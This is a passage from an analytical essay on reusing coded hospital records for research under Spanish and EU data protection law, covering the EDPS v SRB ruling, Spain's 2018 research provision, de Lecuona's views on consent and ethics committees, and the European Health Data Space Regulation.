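Since the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, one also has to ask for whom a file is anonymous. The case began with the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

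The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for every recipient, which counts against de Lecuona's advice to drop the category of anonymous data. Even a detailed file can be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone in it. If the Barcelona hospital sent its heart failure file to a laboratory that had no key and no other data to match it with, the laboratory might not be handling personal data. A second hospital that had treated some of the same patients could probably match the dates of their stays, so the same file would be personal data for that hospital.

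But the Court also held that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, and that this duty must be assessed from the collector's position. The SRB could identify everyone who had commented, so it should have named Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. This second holding matters more for consent forms than the first, and it favours de Lecuona. A hospital that plans to pass on a coded version of the data it collects from patients has to tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient will be unable to identify anyone.

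Brinkmann and colleagues call data of this kind relatively anonymous and say this status can end when the recipient acquires another database or passes the file to someone who has one. They therefore want to bar the recipient from sharing the data or using them in a different setting, even when the data are not personal for that recipient. De Lecuona's demand that committees know about every transfer serves the same purpose.

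The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have taken the Court's first holding further. It would have added to the definition of personal data that information is not personal for everyone merely because someone can identify the person. It would also have let the Commission decide, through implementing acts, when pseudonymised data stop being personal. The EDPB and the EDPS replied that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also objected to giving the Commission a power that affects the scope of data protection law.

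Most member states agreed with the regulators about the definition. In April 2026 the Council's presidency instead proposed a new Article 29a (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The article would move part of Recital 26, including the test of means reasonably likely to be used, into the binding text. It would also instruct the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying someone. By September the member states were discussing a sentence under which pseudonymised data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). The Council's October position keeps the existing definition and clarifies when a person is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but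 raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, White notes.

The Commission's version would have made it easier for laboratories and companies to treat coded patient records as exempt from the GDPR, which de Lecuona wants to prevent. The Council kept the definition, which is closer to her view, but the sentence discussed in September would exempt many of the same recipients if it became law. Under either version, the records would remain personal data for a hospital that keeps the key, and a consent form that called them anonymous would still be wrong.

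## Consent and reuse under Spain's data protection law of 2018

If coded patient records are personal data, a Spanish hospital needs a legal route to use them in research. Under the 2007 law, that usually meant consent. The data protection law in BOE (2018), the official gazette, opened other routes in its seventeenth additional provision.

The provision begins by listing ten older laws, on subjects from patients' rights to medicines and insurance, and treats the health data processing they regulate as covered by the exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR. SESPAS, Spain's public health society, points out that research is the only activity the provision itself regulates. For other uses of health data, the legislature left the safeguards to a future law, and the ten older laws apply until then.

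### The four routes

The first route, Spain's version of broad consent, lets patients consent to research in general areas linked to "a medical or research speciality". The provision does not limit how wide a speciality can be. Cardiology is clear enough, but if public health counts as a research speciality, almost any study of medical records would fit.

The second route concerns people who have already consented to one study. Researchers may reuse their data for studies in related areas. Data from a study of heart failure could thus be used in a later one on irregular heartbeats, while a study of depression in heart patients would be harder to classify. The research centre must first obtain a favourable report from a research ethics committee. It must also explain the new use in an easily accessible place on its website and notify participants electronically of the explanation. Participants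 do not have to consent again. Someone who objects to the new study can presumably withdraw her original consent, but she would have to read the notice to know about the study.

A separate transitional rule, retained in the consolidated text in BOE (2018), covers data that researchers lawfully collected before the 2018 law. Researchers may reuse these data in areas related to the first study's speciality. The rule does not repeat the duties to notify participants and obtain a favourable report, so people who signed forms before the law have weaker written guarantees than those who signed later.

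Neither route helps much with the forty thousand heart failure records, since most of those patients never consented to any research. The third route does, because it allows health research on pseudonymised data without consent. The people who replace the names with codes and keep the key must be technically and functionally separate from the research team. A large hospital can meet this condition by having its records department prepare the file, but a cardiologist who codes her own patients' records and then analyses them alone would breach it, even if she never shows the file to anyone. The researchers must also expressly promise to keep the data confidential and not to re-identify anyone, and there must be specific security measures against re-identification and access by outsiders.

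The holder of the key may re-identify patients if the research reveals a real and specific danger to someone's health or safety or a serious threat to their rights, or if patients need to be re-identified to receive proper care. If the readmissions study found that one model of pacemaker was failing, the hospital could trace the patients who had it and warn them. It could not do so if it had promised anonymity and destroyed the link to their names.

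The 2018 law also rewrote the rule on access to medical records in Spain's patient autonomy law of 2002. Anyone who uses records for research must generally keep identifying details separate from clinical ones to ensure anonymity, unless the patient agrees otherwise. Research under the seventeenth provision is an exception. Under the general rule, this separation still counts as enough for anonymity, which is the mistake de Lecuona finds in consent forms.

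The fourth route is for emergencies. Health authorities and public institutions responsible for public health surveillance may carry out studies without consent in situations of "exceptional relevance and gravity for public health". Companies cannot use this route, nor can universities without surveillance powers. The provision does not specify who decides that such a situation exists or when it has ended. The COVID-19 pandemic began little more than a year after the law took effect. In her guidelines from that year, de Lecuona accepts proportionate restrictions on people's rights for public health reasons, but insists that the authorities may never annul those rights or relax their protection.

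### Safeguards and their weak points

The provision requires an impact assessment whenever the GDPR or the data protection authority does. The assessment must cover the risk of re-identification for both anonymised and pseudonymised data. The legislator shared de Lecuona's doubt that removing names is enough to prevent re-identification.

The law requires a favourable committee report for reuse in a related area. For pseudonymised data, it requires only a "prior report" and does not state that a negative one stops the study. In her 2020 article, de Lecuona describes a favourable opinion as a condition without which no project can go ahead. The wording on pseudonymised data, which can be reused without asking the patients, is weaker than she assumes, though few hospitals would want to ignore a committee's refusal. If there is no committee, the institution needs a report from its data protection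 officer, who advises it on the GDPR, or from another expert in the regulation.

By December 2019, committees that review research involving personal data also had to include a data protection officer or someone with sufficient knowledge of the GDPR. De Lecuona supports this requirement and also wants committees to include data scientists. They would still be needed, because a lawyer who knows the GDPR thoroughly may miss a technical flaw. According to her guidelines, some institutions have brought in data protection officers without respecting their independence. The requirement does little to prevent this, since the same officer can advise a hospital on its impact assessment and then sit on the committee that reviews it.

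Patients may also lose some of their rights. The provision allows exceptions to the rights to see data, correct them, restrict their use and object to it, and lists three circumstances:

- the person exercises the right directly against researchers or research centres that use anonymised or pseudonymised data;
- the request concerns the results of the research;
- the research serves an essential public interest, such as state security.

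It is unclear from the text whether one of these is enough or all three must apply. If one is enough, a research team could reject an objection from the woman with heart failure to its use of her record. That is reasonable if the team cannot tell which record is hers, since she can still go to the hospital that holds the key. But a hospital that runs the study itself is also a research centre, and it is unclear whether the provision would allow it to reject her objection too.

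### What de Lecuona asks of the legislator

The guidelines call the provision "insufficient to deal with research uses" and recommend that the legislator develop it in more detail. They do not list what is missing, but their criticism is plausible because the provision leaves much undefined, including how broad a speciality is, what counts as a related area and when an emergency begins. In 2019 a health association asked the APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority that had examined VISC+, what "health research" meant in the provision and whether it included epidemiological, observational and retrospective studies (Autoridad Catalana de Protección de Datos, 2019). The readmissions study belongs to all three categories. A later bill in the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of the Spanish parliament, proposed conditions for processing and accessing health data that the 2018 law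 did not contain.

In the 2020 article, de Lecuona calls it a common error to suppose that there are too few rules on new technology, and refers readers to the GDPR. She may find the principles adequate but the instructions for applying them insufficient. For example, a committee member may know that data use must be proportionate but not know whether a study of depression is "related" to one of heart failure.

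She also wants the legislature to settle the powers, composition and accreditation of research ethics committees, a task she believes the 2007 law left unfinished. More detailed rules on data will achieve little if the committees applying them are overworked and unsure of their own powers.

De Lecuona proposes separate ethics committees for innovation to relieve the existing committees, which review apps and prediction tools from hospital innovation departments on top of ordinary research projects. The new committees could be fairly centralised, or the authorities could assign the work to a few existing ones. Each kind of committee would have a member on the other so that they share information. This would concentrate scarce expertise, but someone would have to decide which projects count as innovation. A tool that predicts readmissions from old records is research while the team develops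 it and innovation once the hospital tests it on the ward. Without a clear rule, a developer could choose the committee it expected to be more lenient.

Her largest request is for public European infrastructure to store, combine and reuse health data, so that researchers do not depend on American technology companies. In the article she finds it alarming that public health systems have no clouds of their own and that academics have none for sharing research data. This infrastructure would make the third route safer, since a hospital could keep the key on one public system and let researchers work on another. But building it would take money and years of work, and amending the seventeenth provision could not provide it.

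### Consent, and what it cannot do

De Lecuona criticises consent for protecting personal data too little, not to support research without it. The 2020 article concludes that informed consent "as we know it" does not seem enough to ensure that others handle personal data properly, and calls for transparency and accountability as well. *Propuestas para adaptar el Convenio sobre Derechos Humanos y Biomedicina* reworks the article into proposals for updating the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine. De Lecuona would revise the model of consent that developed in the second half of the twentieth century, but would keep free and informed decisions and add a right to control one's data and how others process them. She also thinks that new technologies make the right to withdraw consent more important.

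In their 2018 chapter, de Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada warn against obsessing over informed consent "as if it were the only solution". They argue that citizens should not bear the whole responsibility for protecting their data, because they have no duty to look after collective interests and know far less than those who run the databases. They add that individual autonomy cannot be an excuse for unregulated use of health data.

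Neither the 2020 article nor the Oviedo chapter mentions broad consent by name. De Lecuona's demand for specified purposes might count against it, and her preference for transparency over repeated consent might count for it, but neither text contains a conclusion about the first route.

There is a good practical case for the third. If the hospital could use only the records of patients who agreed, it would leave out patients who had died, many of them among the sickest, and heart failure might look milder than it is. The case for keeping consent central is that pseudonymisation protects a patient's identity but doesn't give her a choice. She may object to a study's aim or sponsor even if nobody will learn that her record was in it.

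De Lecuona's guidelines allow for both arguments. They defend a system based on solidarity in which people can always decline to take part without suffering for it. Such a system requires at least a way to opt out, which the third route does not expressly provide.

### Presumed consent and the way out of PADRIS

PADRIS, the Catalan programme that succeeded VISC+, included everyone's records unless they objected. De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada complain that nobody had properly debated whether this was the best model, but they do not reject it. They write of moving towards "solid systems of presumed consent" and see public participation as the way to earn the necessary trust. Their conditions are strong governance, transparency and accountability, some control over how others use the data, and assurance that the aims and results can benefit the population.

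The term "presumed consent" is slightly misleading in law. Recital 32 of the GDPR states that silence or inactivity does not amount to consent, so a system of presumed consent needs another legal basis. In Spain, the route for pseudonymised data can now provide one. The right to object then has to protect people in place of consent, which is why the two authors care so much about how people opt out.

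They want opting out to be simple, accessible and confidential, with no justification required. They call it unacceptable to make people opt out by email or to ask them why. They cite no document for either practice and also write that PADRIS had yet to define its exit procedure, so it is unclear whether these were settled rules or plans.

They object to email partly because a patient who wants to protect her privacy would have to send her name and probably her health card number through a channel that may not be secure. Email also excludes people who do not use it. Email would be a reasonable option alongside a form at the health centre and a secure website, but a poor one on its own.

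The authors want people to be able to opt out without giving reasons, which is more than the GDPR gives them. Article 21(6) lets people object to research on their data "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation", and not at all if the research is necessary for a public interest task. An administration that asked for reasons could therefore have cited the regulation. But the authors have the better argument for a system that never asked people to join. A patient who has to explain that she wants to hide a psychiatric diagnosis or an abortion must disclose what she hopes to keep private, and an official then has to judge whether her reason is good enough.

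### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation (Regulation 2025/327), which the EU adopted in 2025, meets several of these conditions. It requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make the data available for approved secondary uses. It entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from March 2029, and those on genetic and clinical trial data from March 2031. De Lecuona wrote the texts discussed here before the EU adopted the regulation, so they offer a standard for judging it but not an assessment of it.

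An applicant needs a permit from a national health data access body, which examines the purpose, the data requested and the safeguards. De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada had called it potentially perverse to rely on research ethics committees as the only guarantors of such a system. The access body adds a second examination, though under the regulation national law determines whether an ethics committee must also review the project. The permit holder works in a secure processing environment and must publish the results within 18 months of finishing.

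The regulation's rules on leaving the system are in line with the two authors' position. Article 71 lets people opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and later change their minds. The mechanism must be accessible and easy to understand, but the regulation does not prescribe a channel, so its confidentiality will depend on each country. Opting out does not affect permits that the access body has already granted. A member state may also pass a law letting public bodies use the data anyway for certain important public purposes if they cannot obtain them in time by other means.

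Article 54 prohibits using the data to advertise or market products, or to make decisions that harm people, including decisions about jobs, insurance and credit. The 2018 chapter warned that uncontrolled reuse could lead to discrimination in employment and life insurance. The ban on marketing would cover the travel agency in de Lecuona's example of a disguised data market if it tried to obtain its profiles this way.

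Unlike PADRIS, the regulation lets companies apply for data on the same terms as universities. The access body can charge fees to cover the cost of supplying the data, but a company may sell a product it develops with the data. The regulation also treats innovation and the training of algorithms as scientific research, so both go through the same permit procedure. De Lecuona had wanted separate ethics committees for innovation, and a member state could still create them. The regulation partly fulfils her wish for public infrastructure. It provides for public access bodies and a network connecting them across borders, but it does not require the public sector to own the computers.

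Member states will no longer be able to require consent for secondary use of ordinary patient records under this system, though they may set stricter rules for genetic and some other sensitive data. Most patients will therefore have no individual say beyond the right to opt out. Until at least March 2029, a Barcelona hospital that wants to study its heart failure records without consent will have to rely on the 2018 provision, which gives patients no comparable right to opt out without giving a reason.
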